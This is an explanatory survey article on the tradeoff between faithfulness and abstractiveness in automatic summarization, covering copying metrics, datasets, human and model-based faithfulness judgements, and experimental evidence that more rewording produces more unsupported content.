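# The faithfulness–abstractiveness tradeoff in automatic summarization

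## What do "faithful" and "abstractive" mean, and how are they measured?

In automatic summarization, a computer program shortens a text (the source) while keeping its main information. The more a summary rewords the source, the more statements it tends to contain that the source does not support. This is the faithfulness–abstractiveness tradeoff. Summaries that copy the source's wording contain fewer such errors but fit less information into the same space.

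Faithfulness matters because people who read a summary instead of the source have nothing to check the summary against. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) describes a news article that reported the death of the world's oldest person, a few weeks after her 117th birthday, and gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898. A summarization system wrote that she had died on that date. This error is obvious, but a reader would have to open the article to notice a wrong date that was plausible. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found such errors in about 6% of the summary sentences written by GPT-5, a much stronger language model that OpenAI released in 2025.

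### From copying to rewording

An extractive summary consists of passages, usually whole sentences, taken from the source. An abstractive summary may use words and phrases that are not in the source, as human-written summaries usually do. See, Liu and Manning (2017) draw this distinction in *Get To The Point*. They note that copying large chunks of the source ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but that paraphrase, generalization and the use of outside knowledge require new wording.

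Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, define the difference mathematically for shortening a sentence of M words to N words. A compressive system picks N of the M words and keeps their order. A fully extractive system also uses only source words but may rearrange and repeat them. An abstractive system may use any N words from its whole vocabulary. Each step allows more possible summaries, and so more room for error. For an 18-word sentence and an 8-word summary, there are 43,758 ways to delete words, about 11 billion ways to choose source words in any order with repetition, and about 4 × 10³⁷ ways to choose freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Rush and colleagues note that the literature uses the terms inconsistently, and that some systems described by their makers as abstractive would be extractive under this definition.

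Most summaries fall between the two ends. Durmus and colleagues sort summary sentences by how they were derived from the source. The sentences closest to copying repeat a whole source sentence, and the next closest repeat an unbroken piece of one. Deletion removes words from a source sentence. For example, a system can cut a sentence about a capybara named Joejoe, who lives in Las Vegas and has almost 60,000 followers on Instagram, down to "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers". Fusion joins pieces of two or more source sentences, and could produce the same summary if the article named the animal in one sentence and gave its follower count in the next. Free paraphrase is further still from copying. In an example from Rush and colleagues, a system shortened a sentence in which the Russian defense minister called for "the creation of a joint front for combating global terrorism" to "russia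 calls for joint front against terrorism", replacing the minister with the country and "for combating" with "against".

A system's label is a poor guide to where its output lies on this range. See and colleagues built an abstractive system, yet 35% of the sentences it wrote were whole sentences from the article, compared with 1.3% in human-written summaries. When Durmus and colleagues ran the same system, another 34% of its sentences were unbroken pieces of source sentences. Any claim about abstractive summaries therefore needs a measure of how abstractive they are.

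### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful when the source supports everything in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as unfaithful if it contains any stretch of words that the source does not support, but allows paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source.

Nor does faithfulness depend on whether the source is right. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use the word "factuality" for the property, but by it they mean consistency with the input and not truth. Take this sentence as the source:

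> The committee approved the budget on Monday after a two-hour debate, but only for the first six months.

Suppose the reporter wrongly wrote that the vote took place on Monday, when it took place on Tuesday. A summary that repeats "Monday" is still faithful to the article, and correcting the day to "Tuesday" would make it unfaithful.

Unsupported content, which many papers call hallucination, either contradicts the source or adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the source states only that a committee approved a budget, "The committee rejected the budget" contradicts it. "The committee approved the budget by five votes to four" may well be correct, but the source doesn't give the count. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write this distinction in logical notation in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. For a reference text R and a claim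 c, R ⊨ ¬c means that the text contradicts the claim, while R ⊭ c means only that the text does not support it. Unsupported claims include every contradicted claim, along with many that the text does not contradict.

Maynez and colleagues classify errors slightly differently, by where the material came from. An intrinsic error misuses material from the source. For example, one system summarized an article that mentioned Sadiq Khan as a candidate for mayor of London and called him a "former London mayor". An extrinsic error adds material that is not in the source. Another system gave the year of the election as 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article. Maynez and colleagues argued for tolerating true additions, since a good summary may draw on background knowledge, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. Such tolerance would excuse few of the extrinsic additions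 they found, because more than 90% were wrong.

It is also hard to decide what counts as "implied by the source". An article on the golfer Jack Nicklaus said that in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and a summary turned this into the youngest winner of the Masters Tournament. A golf fan will call that supported, but someone who does not know what the jacket means cannot tell. Ding and colleagues labeled such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that the source implies them only when combined with outside knowledge. They used "Contradicting" for sentences that conflict with the source and "Fabricated" for those that neither the source nor outside knowledge supports. Two annotators checked each of 2,044 summary sentences. On average, about 9% of a model's sentences were Out-Dependent, which is higher than GPT-5's rate of outright errors. A study's error rate can therefore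 depend as much on how it treats outside knowledge as on the errors themselves.

### Measuring how much a summary copies

The standard measures come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, who had collected 1.3 million news summaries and wanted to describe how editors write them. Their program starts at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run of words from there on that also occurs in the source. It marks this run as a copied fragment and continues after it. If the word occurs nowhere in the source, the program marks it as new and moves on by one. Three quantities follow, with all lengths in words:

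- coverage = sum of the fragment lengths ÷ length of the summary
- density = sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ length of the summary
- compression ratio = length of the source ÷ length of the summary

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments, whether those fragments are one long quotation or scattered single words. Density gives long fragments more weight by adding up the squares of the fragment lengths and dividing by the number of words in the summary. In an example from Grusky and colleagues, a 10-word summary contains copied fragments of 3 and 4 words, so its coverage is 7/10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) describes density as the average length of the copied spans, which is close but not exact, since the average span here is 3.5 words. Density is an average over all the summary's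 words, where each copied word counts for the length of its fragment and each new word counts for zero.

Another common measure is the share of new n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words in the summary that do not occur in the source. The share rises quickly with n, since one changed word alters every n-gram that contains it.

Here are three summaries of the committee sentence, which has 18 words.

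| | Summary | Copied fragments (words) | Coverage | Density | Compression ratio | New words | New word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The committee approved the budget on Monday | 7 | 1 | 7 | 2.57 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| B | The committee passed the budget for six months | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0.875 | 1.625 | 2.25 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| C | The committee approved the budget after six months | 5, 1, 2 | 1 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 |

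Summary A copies all its words from the source but omits the condition. The source supports everything in A, yet the omission will lead a reader who sees only A to take the budget as settled. Summary B replaces one verb and keeps the condition, but scores far lower on both measures of copying. Summary C uses only the source's words but invents a six-month wait before the vote. Grusky and colleagues warned that a summary with high coverage can rearrange the source's words to convey ideas that are not in it. C still ties with A on coverage and beats B on density, because both measures record copying rather than faithfulness.

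The share of new n-grams can mislead in the opposite direction, because it counts errors as well as good rewording. In tests by See and colleagues, their weakest system produced more new n-grams than their best one, but some of these were miscopied words and fabrications. One article said Nigeria's new president was confident he could "thwart criminals". The weakest system wrote "destabilize nigeria's economy" instead, which scores well for novelty even though it is wrong.

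Some recent work uses labels that confuse abstractiveness with unfaithfulness. In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) take the share of non-overlapping wording in a system's summary and in the human-written one, cube both and divide the first by the second. They class a ratio above 2 as high "hallucination risk", which applied to 22 summaries by a system called Pegasus on one set of 50 news articles. They suggest using the ratio to select summaries for manual checking, which is reasonable, but it is based only on word counts. If Summary A were the human-written version, the faithful Summary B would be classed as high risk.

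If a summary copies a long sentence but replaces "verdict" with "decision" in the middle, the copied fragment splits in two and density drops sharply, though the text has hardly changed. Dreyer and colleagues fixed this weakness with a score called MINT, which is 1 minus the harmonic mean of five numbers. Four are the shares of the summary's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that occur in the source. The fifth is the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order, gaps allowed, as a share of the summary's length. A higher score means a more abstractive summary. For an article about a panda cub at the National Zoo in Washington, summaries that scored 46% and 67% correctly described the cub's debut in a five-minute live stream. A third, which scored 79.5%, incorrectly described the cub's birth on Wednesday, live-streamed and lasting five minutes.

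Researchers still use coverage and density with today's language models. For example, *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies both formulas to answers that models write from a supplied text.

### Four datasets

Most of the experiments draw on four collections of texts paired with summaries that people wrote.

- CNN/DailyMail pairs online news articles with their bullet-point highlights; See and colleagues trained on 287,226 such pairs.
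- XSum, by Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the one-sentence introduction that opened each of them.
- Gigaword, as Rush and colleagues used it, pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline, about 4 million times over.
- WikiHow, by Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *WikiHow*, contains more than 200,000 how-to texts, each with a summary assembled from the bold lines that open its steps.

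XSum and CNN/DailyMail differ widely in how much their human summaries copy from the articles. Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words and 83% of the word pairs in XSum's summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% and 54% for the CNN articles. The human summaries are also not a reliable standard of faithfulness. XSum uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues found that almost 77% of XSum's human summaries contain unsupported content. Ladhak and colleagues avoided XSum for that reason, and avoided CNN/DailyMail because its summaries copy too much to test rewording well.

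Compression ratios can rank datasets differently depending on how they are calculated. Koupaee and Wang divide the average length of an article sentence by that of a summary sentence, and report 2.38 for WikiHow and 1.44 for CNN/DailyMail. By this measure, WikiHow summaries are more condensed. When the average lengths of whole texts are used instead, the ratio is about 9 for WikiHow (580 words to 62) and about 14 for CNN/DailyMail (781 to 56), so CNN/DailyMail summaries are more condensed.

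Two of the collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, are also used to test whether a model can spot an unfaithful summary. *Thomson* (2026) includes yes/no tests built on each, and describes word overlap as the weaker cue on XSum.

### How faithfulness is judged

A program can count copied words exactly. Faithfulness takes a judgement about meaning, and researchers have obtained it in four ways.

Researchers usually rely on human annotators to measure faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read each of 2,500 article-summary pairs and mark the unsupported text, ignoring the summary's quality. Durmus and colleagues first asked crowd workers whether a sentence made sense, which removed cases like "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3". Workers then judged whether the remaining sentences were faithful and, if not, whether the information was absent from the source or in conflict with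 it. Dreyer and colleagues had each worker judge just one randomly chosen summary sentence against the nine most similar sentences in the source. Only 15% of applicants passed the entry test, and the results correlated highly with those of professionals who read everything.

These designs give different error rates. Errors look much rarer when counted per sentence than per summary. If 6% of sentences contain an error and errors fall independently, about 27% of five-sentence summaries contain at least one. Annotators also disagree more about summaries that reword more of the source. In the study by Durmus and colleagues, about 70% of workers sided with the majority on sentences from XSum systems, against 76% to 95% on CNN/DailyMail. With two options, at least 50% must side with the majority, so 70% is weak agreement.

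Trained classifiers require fewer resources. Some test for entailment, meaning whether the source logically implies the summary. FactCC was trained to tell real sentences from ones corrupted by rule, and DAE checks the grammatical links between words one at a time. The evidence on how well entailment works is mixed. Maynez and colleagues found that it correlated with human judgements of faithfulness better than measures of word overlap did. Durmus and colleagues, using a different entailment model, found no significant correlation with human judgements on either CNN/DailyMail or XSum. They suspect that such models rely on shared words, and classifiers do tend to give copied text higher scores.

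Durmus and colleagues proposed question answering instead. Their program hides a name or phrase in a summary sentence, turns the rest into a question, and has a second program answer it from the source. If the answer differs from the hidden phrase, the summary is probably wrong. In one summary, the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid were returning for a match. When asked who could return along with Reid, the program found "Ross Wallace" in the article, which exposed the error. The method's scores correlated with human scores at 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum, compared with about 0.12 and roughly zero for word overlap. These correlations are higher than those of the alternatives they tried, but still weak. In a sample of 100 questions, the answering program behaved correctly on 78. The method also penalizes correct answers that are worded differently, such as "Donald Trump" with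 and without the title of president.

The newest practice is to have a large language model judge the summary, given the source and a set of instructions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had both people and models rate summaries for faithfulness on a scale. Some models are much better judges than others. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the judges' verdicts on single sentences differed from a human annotator's in 10% to 14% of cases for the best model, Qwen3-32B, and in up to 29% for the worst. Instructions tuned on one sample may also work less well on another. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) measured agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Kimi model scored 0.71 both on the examples used for tuning and on new ones, while DeepSeek fell from 0.56 to 0.35.

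A judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions. Valjakka and colleagues had seven language models label 900 answers to quiz-like questions. Some instructions told the judge to flag any claim that the reference answer did not support, and others to flag only claims that contradicted it or were false. A correct answer with a true extra detail is an error under the first rule but acceptable under the second. The human annotators had judged correctness, and for most pairings of judge and answering model, the second kind of instruction brought the labels closer to theirs. Valjakka and colleagues note that the stricter rule is often the intended one in summarization. Abstractive summaries are more likely to be flagged under that rule, since it counts true details from outside the source as errors.

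## Do summaries that paraphrase more contain more unsupported content?

Summaries that paraphrased more did contain more unsupported content in the systems on which researchers first tested this. The evidence comes from three studies with human judges, all on systems built between 2017 and 2021, so the error rates do not carry over to current language models. The earliest study compares different systems, so many factors besides rewording could explain its result. The later two hold more of these factors constant.

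### Comparing different systems

An early hint came from *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2019), in which people judged summary sentences that combined material from several places in the source. The sentences came from five summarization systems. Most were grammatical, but many were unfaithful to the article. Dreyer and colleagues, describing this work, note that sentences that simply joined copied fragments tended to be more faithful than those that combined them in more complex ways.

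Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to all kinds of reworded sentences, again with five systems. The pointer-generator, built by See and colleagues, can copy a word from the source or choose one from its vocabulary at each step. FastRL picks out important sentences, then condenses them. BottomUp first picks out words likely to belong in the summary and can copy only those. BERTSUM builds on BERT, a language model trained on a large body of text before it was trained to summarize. TConvS2S has no copying mechanism, and Durmus and colleagues ran it only on XSum.

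How much a system paraphrased depended more on its training data than on its design. When the pointer-generator was trained on CNN/DailyMail, 7% of the three-word sequences in its summaries did not appear in the source article, compared with 91% when it was trained on XSum. For BERTSUM, the figures were 23% and 91%.

For each system on each dataset, Durmus and colleagues sampled 1,000 summary sentences, excluding any that copied a whole source sentence or a continuous part of one. They kept the sentences that at least four of five crowd workers found meaningful, and workers judged 200 of these for faithfulness. A system's score is the share of workers who chose "faithful", averaged over its sentences.

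| Dataset | System | New three-word runs in the judged sentences | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator | 13% | 70% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 50% | 68% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BottomUp | 42% | 64% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BERTSUM | 39% | 95% |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 97% | 40% |
| XSum | TConvS2S | 99% | 39% |
| XSum | BERTSUM | 98% | 61% |

The pointer-generator's faithfulness fell from 70% on CNN/DailyMail to 40% on XSum, where summaries paraphrase more, and BERTSUM's fell from 95% to 61%. The tradeoff appears only between the datasets. Within CNN/DailyMail, BERTSUM used three times as many new three-word sequences as the pointer-generator and was far more faithful.

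That counterexample depends heavily on how the sentences were sampled. About 70% of the pointer-generator's sentences on CNN/DailyMail were copies of the kind that Durmus and colleagues left out, compared with 14% of BERTSUM's. If those copies are included and all counted as faithful, the share of faithful sentences rises to about 91% for the pointer-generator and 96% for BERTSUM. Dreyer and colleagues later had people judge sentences from the two systems' full output, including copies, and found faithfulness rates of 92.5% for the pointer-generator and 90.0% for BERTSUM. With 600 summaries from each system, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The two systems' full summaries were therefore about equally faithful, but the pointer-generator reached that level by copying most of its sentences, and about 30% of the sentences it did change were unfaithful.

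On XSum, BERTSUM scored 61% in the study by Durmus and colleagues and 37% in the study by Dreyer and colleagues, who used different workers and did not first remove sentences that made no sense. In both studies, scores were much lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, but scores from different studies are not comparable.

The type of error also differed between datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, contradictions were more common, and most errors came from wrongly combining parts of the article. One article quoted the Duchess of Cambridge telling well-wishers when her baby was due, but the summary attributed to her a quotation about the duke's plans to attend commemorations. On XSum, additions were more common. One article said the basketball player Odom's condition was unknown, but the summary said he had died in a helicopter crash in Nevada.

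The fall between the datasets is weak evidence about the effect of rewording, because CNN/DailyMail and XSum also differ in their articles and summary lengths. In addition, most of XSum's human summaries contain unsupported content, which a system may learn to imitate. The 40% for the pointer-generator on XSum also overstates its faithfulness. Workers judged its XSum sentences nonsensical in about a third of their verdicts, and Durmus and colleagues dropped such sentences before judging the rest for faithfulness.

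### Training one model on different amounts of copying

To avoid differences between systems, Ladhak and colleagues used only one, BART. Like BERT, BART is a language model already trained on a large body of text, and researchers then train it further to summarize. They sorted the training examples by the coverage of the human summary and split them into four groups. Each Gigaword group held more than 900,000 examples. The WikiHow groups held between 207,000 and 328,000 single paragraphs, each with a one-sentence summary.

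They then trained a separate BART model on each group, without any step to make it more faithful, and had the models summarize a random sample of 200 texts. Three crowd workers judged each summary.

| Training group | Gigaword: coverage | Gigaword: faithful | WikiHow: coverage | WikiHow: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 81.3% |
| Second | 60.6% | 79.5% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
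| Third | 73.6% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 87.6% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.2% |

(The article's own table of these results appears to print the two WikiHow columns the wrong way round. It gives a model trained on all the WikiHow data a coverage of 88.3% and a faithfulness of 82.5%, whereas two other tables in the article put its coverage at about 83% and its faithfulness at 87% or 88%.)

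Faithfulness rose with copying at every step on both datasets, but not evenly. On Gigaword, it rose almost 8 points over the first 10 points of extra coverage, but only 2.5 over the last 13. With 200 summaries per model, each faithfulness figure has a standard error of up to 3 points, so that last increase could be chance, but the full rise of 17 points is very unlikely to be. WikiHow's full rise of 9 points is less certain, but still more than chance would usually produce.

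These results are averages, and a reworded summary can still be faithful. For example, a paragraph about outsourcing work supports both of the following summaries. The model trained on data with the least copying wrote "Conduct an initial search for qualified contractors and freelancers," and the one trained on data with the most copying wrote "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work."

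Ladhak and colleagues connect the four points for each dataset into a trade-off curve, which shows how faithful an ordinary system is at each level of copying. They use the curve as a baseline for methods meant to improve faithfulness, since a method that merely makes a system copy more will move it along the curve, not above it. A BART model trained in the ordinary way on all the Gigaword examples fell about 4 points below the curve, with a faithfulness of 83.3% at a coverage of 76.1%.

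A weakness of the design is that the groups may differ in more than copying. The Gigaword groups are well matched in length, with sources of 31 to 32 words and summaries of about 8 words. In WikiHow, the average source grows from 51 words in the group with the least copying to 92 in the group with the most, while the average summary shrinks from 7.6 words to 5.5. The models trained on more copying therefore learned to write shorter summaries, which have less room for errors. This makes Gigaword the better test, but even there, human summaries with low coverage may more often contain facts that are missing from the source, so a model trained on them could learn to add unsupported facts as well as to paraphrase.

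Ladhak and colleagues expect the method to work poorly on datasets whose human summaries all copy a similar amount from the source, because the models trained on the four groups would then be similar.

### Changing only how a trained model chooses its words

Dreyer and colleagues avoided the problem of unmatched training groups by leaving the trained model alone. They changed only the decoding, which is the procedure that turns a model's word probabilities into a text. A summarization model gives a probability to each possible next word, and so to each possible summary, and ordinary decoding searches for a summary with a high probability. Dreyer and colleagues multiplied that probability by a discount for every fragment the summary copies:

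discount = 2^(−length² / h²)

Here length is the number of words in the fragment, and the researchers choose h, the fragment length at which the probability is halved. With h = 4, a two-word fragment multiplies the probability by 0.84, a four-word fragment by 0.5 and an eight-word fragment by 0.06.

Squaring the fragment lengths penalizes one long fragment more than several short ones with the same total length. Two four-word fragments multiply the probability by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one eight-word fragment multiplies it by about 0.06. Dreyer and colleagues wanted to penalize long fragments more because readers will recognize ten consecutive words as copied, but not ten words scattered across the article. A smaller h makes the penalty stricter, so with h = 2, even a four-word fragment multiplies the probability by about 0.06. To encourage copying instead, they divide the probability by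 the discount, which turns the penalty into a reward.

The program applies the penalty as it generates each word. If h = 4 and the next word would extend a copied fragment from three words to four, the program multiplies that word's probability by 0.74. The model can still copy the word if its reduced probability is high enough relative to the alternatives.

The researchers used existing BART models for CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and trained two more on Multi-News, a collection of news article clusters, each summarized by a professional editor. One Multi-News model received the first 800 words of a cluster and the other only the first 500. Each of the four models summarized its own test articles under several settings. Workers judged 600 summaries in each of 17 settings, or 10,200 in all. Repeating the judgements on one set of 600 gave 92.0% instead of 91.2%, so the procedure was fairly stable.

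The MINT score is 0 for sentences copied in their original order and rises with rewording. Each cell in this table gives the MINT score followed by the percentage of summaries judged faithful, both from Dreyer and colleagues (2023).

| Training data | Copying rewarded (h = 2) | Ordinary decoding | Mild penalty (h = 4) | Strong penalty (h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 9.7 / 94.8 | 17.6 / 91.2 | 43.5 / 87.0 | 70.8 / 76.7 |
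| Multi-News, 800 words | 26.8 / 82.2 | 37.0 / 73.5 | 56.1 / 68.5 | 76.2 / 53.5 |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 33.6 / 73.5 | 45.9 / 66.5 | 62.3 / 59.7 | 79.7 / 46.5 |
| XSum | 74.5 / 51.7 | 80.8 / 45.3 | 84.0 / 43.7 | 88.3 / 40.7 |

The XSum model paraphrased so much that Dreyer and colleagues added a stronger reward, with h = 1. This lowered its MINT score to 55.8 but raised its faithfulness to only 53.7%.

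Every step toward more rewording lowered faithfulness in all four models. Some drops, such as the 1.6 points between ordinary decoding and the mild penalty on XSum, are small enough to be chance, but all 13 steps, counting the extra one for XSum, went in the same direction.

A penalty on copying may reduce faithfulness partly because it forces the model away from the words to which it assigns the highest probability, and the second-best words are worse. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because a reward for copying also forces the model away from its first choice, yet it raised faithfulness in all four models, by between 4 and 9 points. *BLooP* (2026), a method for current language models, uses the same effect. It makes a model copy more, which improves faithfulness but modestly reduces new wording.

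On CNN/DailyMail, the mild penalty more than doubled the MINT score and lowered faithfulness by 4 points, but the summaries overlapped with the human-written ones as much as before. Judges who compared the two versions found the more reworded one more informative in 46.5% of cases and the ordinary one in 36.5%. They also found the more reworded version slightly more coherent. On XSum, where ordinary decoding already rewords almost everything, about 65% of comparisons ended in a tie and the rest slightly favored the ordinary version. A system that copies heavily can therefore benefit from rewording more, even though some of its statements will become less reliable.

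### How the size of the effect varies

All three studies found that summaries with more rewording were less faithful, but faithfulness did not fall at a single rate. In the experiment by Dreyer and colleagues, for every 10-point rise in MINT, faithfulness fell by about 3 points for the CNN/DailyMail model, about 4 for the XSum model and about 6 for the two Multi-News models. XSum's total fall of 13 points was smaller than CNN/DailyMail's 18, but it occurred over about half the range of rewording.

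The models' starting levels of faithfulness differ even more than their slopes. Under ordinary decoding, the CNN/DailyMail model was 46 points more faithful than the XSum model. When the strong penalty raised the CNN/DailyMail model's MINT score to 70.8 and the reward lowered the XSum model's to 74.5, the gap was still 25 points. More than half of the original gap therefore comes from something other than the amount of rewording, perhaps the articles or the human summaries that the models learned from. This also weakens the comparison between CNN/DailyMail and XSum by Durmus and colleagues, since much of the drop they found probably has the same source.

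To compare models at equal rewording, Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results and read off the faithfulness at a MINT score of 50. It was 84.4% for CNN/DailyMail, 68.9% and 64.4% for the Multi-News models with input cut to 800 and 500 words, and 56.7% for XSum. The XSum figure is an extrapolation, because even the strongest reward left that model above 50. The two Multi-News models learned from the same articles and human summaries, but cutting the articles to 500 words removed more of the text that the summaries drew on. Dreyer and colleagues think this made the 500-word model produce more unsupported content.

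Running a system under several settings is not always possible, so they also proposed a score that needs only one set of summaries:

adjusted score = (2 × faithfulness + MINT) / 3

On CNN/DailyMail, the pointer-generator was the most faithful of the five systems compared, at 92.5%, but its MINT score was only 5.5, which gives it an adjusted score of 63.5. BART, with 91.2% and 16.8, scores higher, at 66.4. The adjusted score corrects for systems that are faithful only because they change so little. But the weight of 2 on faithfulness is a convention, as Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge, and it can favor the version that people who rely on the summaries would not choose. Under the strong penalty on copying, BART scores 74.7 on CNN/DailyMail with about 23% of its summaries judged unfaithful. With copying rewarded, it scores 66.5 with about 5% judged unfaithful.

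Systems that reword to the same degree can be compared without any such weighting, and their faithfulness still differs widely. On CNN/DailyMail, BART and BottomUp had almost identical MINT scores, 16.8 and 17.2, but judges found 91.2% of BART's summaries faithful and only 67.3% of BottomUp's. Part of the reason may be that BottomUp joins pieces of two source sentences. Durmus and colleagues found this in 22% of its sentences, twice the share for the pointer-generator. Such a sentence can consist entirely of copied words and still connect people and events that the article did not connect.

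## Is paraphrasing itself the cause?

Joining facts is one of several ways in which summaries that reword more tend to differ from copied ones, and any of these differences could be what makes them less faithful. There are four main explanations besides rewording itself:

- Summaries that reword heavily also join facts from different parts of the article, and a system can join them wrongly.
- Many systems learned from human summaries containing facts that the article lacks, and so learned to add facts of their own.
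- A model that chooses its own words can write what was usual in its training data instead of what the article states.
- The programs and people who judge faithfulness mistake some faithful rewording for error.

### Joining facts from several sentences

BottomUp made this kind of error in the example from Durmus and colleagues about the world's oldest person, giving her date of birth as her date of death. The article reported her death in one sentence and gave the birth date of "the great-grandmother" in the next. To combine the two correctly, a system has to recognize that both sentences are about the same woman and that the date is that of her birth.

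A system can also attach a fact to the wrong subject. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, call this an entity error. In their example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, while a COVID-19 vaccine is still some way off, but the summary reads "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." In a coreference error, a pronoun refers to the wrong person or thing, or to nothing.

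Pagnoni and colleagues had three annotators label the errors in 2,250 summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, the most common were entity and coreference errors, and joining parts of the article incorrectly can produce either. On XSum, the most common were entity errors and statements with no basis in the article, and incorrect joining does not explain those unsupported statements.

Lebanoff and colleagues studied joined sentences directly. They took 600 summary sentences that each seemed to draw on two sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article, 500 from systems and 100 from human summaries. A program highlighted the two article sentences that shared the most words with the summary sentence, and about four workers judged each case. On average, they found 61.7% of the systems' sentences faithful, compared with 88.4% of the human ones. The result depended heavily on how the sentence joined its material:

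| Method of joining | Faithful | How well the highlighted sentences covered the content |
|---|---|---|
| Two copied pieces of similar length | 82.6% | 94.4% |
| Two copied pieces of unequal length | 69.4% | 84.6% |
| A pronoun or description swapped for one from the other sentence | 53.1% | 77.6% |
| Any other method | 25.2% | 27.0% |

Joining two copied pieces of similar length still produced an unfaithful sentence about 17% of the time, without any paraphrasing. The 25.2% is probably too low, because the program often highlighted the wrong article sentences in those cases, which may have misled the workers. The study also has no control group of sentences drawn from a single article sentence. As the nearest comparison, Lebanoff and colleagues cite Falke and colleagues, who found that 25% of the outputs of similar systems were unfaithful, compared with 38% of the joined sentences in this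 study.

Summaries that copy less join sentences more often. In CNN/DailyMail, 32% of the sentences in human summaries are made by joining sentences, compared with only 6% in the pointer-generator's summaries. *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) points out that a summarizer gets no reward for joining sentences correctly, so systems had little chance to learn to do it well. *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) finds that joining was hard even for systems that otherwise did well, and argues that summarization will work well only when systems can fully recognize where two sentences refer to the same thing.

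Better models reduce some of these errors more than others. In Pagnoni and colleagues' study, 62% of BottomUp's CNN/DailyMail summaries contained an error, compared with 23% for BERTSUM and 27% for BART. BERTSUM and BART, the newer models, improved mainly on errors within a single statement, so wrong pronouns and wrong links between statements made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

If joining is the main problem, rewording one sentence at a time should be fairly safe. August, Lo and colleagues (2024) provide a little evidence for this in *Know Your Audience*. They first had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, summarize scientific papers in simpler language, and 14 of the 120 resulting texts contained incorrect information. In a later study, they gave a newer model, GPT-3.5, one sentence at a time, told it to explain details instead of dropping them, and found no incorrect statements.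 But the model had changed along with the method, and they think the newer model may be the reason. A single author also did all the checking.

### Learning from mismatched summaries

Systems trained on XSum's human-written summaries learned to add facts. Maynez and colleagues found that 73.1% of these summaries contain material that is not in the article, and 7.4% misuse material that is. A summary was counted only if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words. The journalists who wrote the summaries were drawing on their own knowledge, not being careless. If an article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two, a journalist would still write "President Obama".

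A system trained on such pairs is repeatedly shown "good" summaries that contain details not found in the article. The four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested added material in 63% to 72% of their summaries, close to the human rate. They lacked the journalists' knowledge, so most of their additions were wrong. The systems also misused material from the article in 17% to 20% of summaries, more than twice the human rate. Imitation explains the additions well but leaves much of the misuse unexplained.

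*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this experimentally. Several language models summarized 100 articles from each dataset, first with only an instruction and then with five example articles from the dataset and their human-written summaries added before the request. The models were not retrained. Three crowd workers judged each summary. The table gives the average share of summaries judged faithful for four versions of GPT-3, including three "Instruct" versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

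| Model | CNN/DailyMail, no examples | CNN/DailyMail, five examples | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci (largest) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Instruct Curie | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Instruct Ada (smallest) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3, largest, no instruction training | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Five examples from XSum made all four models less faithful, by 11 to 20 points. A drop of 20 points on 100 articles is far larger than chance would produce. Adding examples did not in itself cause the drop, because five from CNN/DailyMail did little harm to the Instruct models and raised the plain GPT-3's faithfulness from 0.76 to 0.99. PEGASUS, a summarization model trained on each dataset's full set of human summaries, scored 0.97 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.57 on XSum. The human summaries themselves scored 0.84 on CNN/DailyMail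 and 0.37 on XSum.

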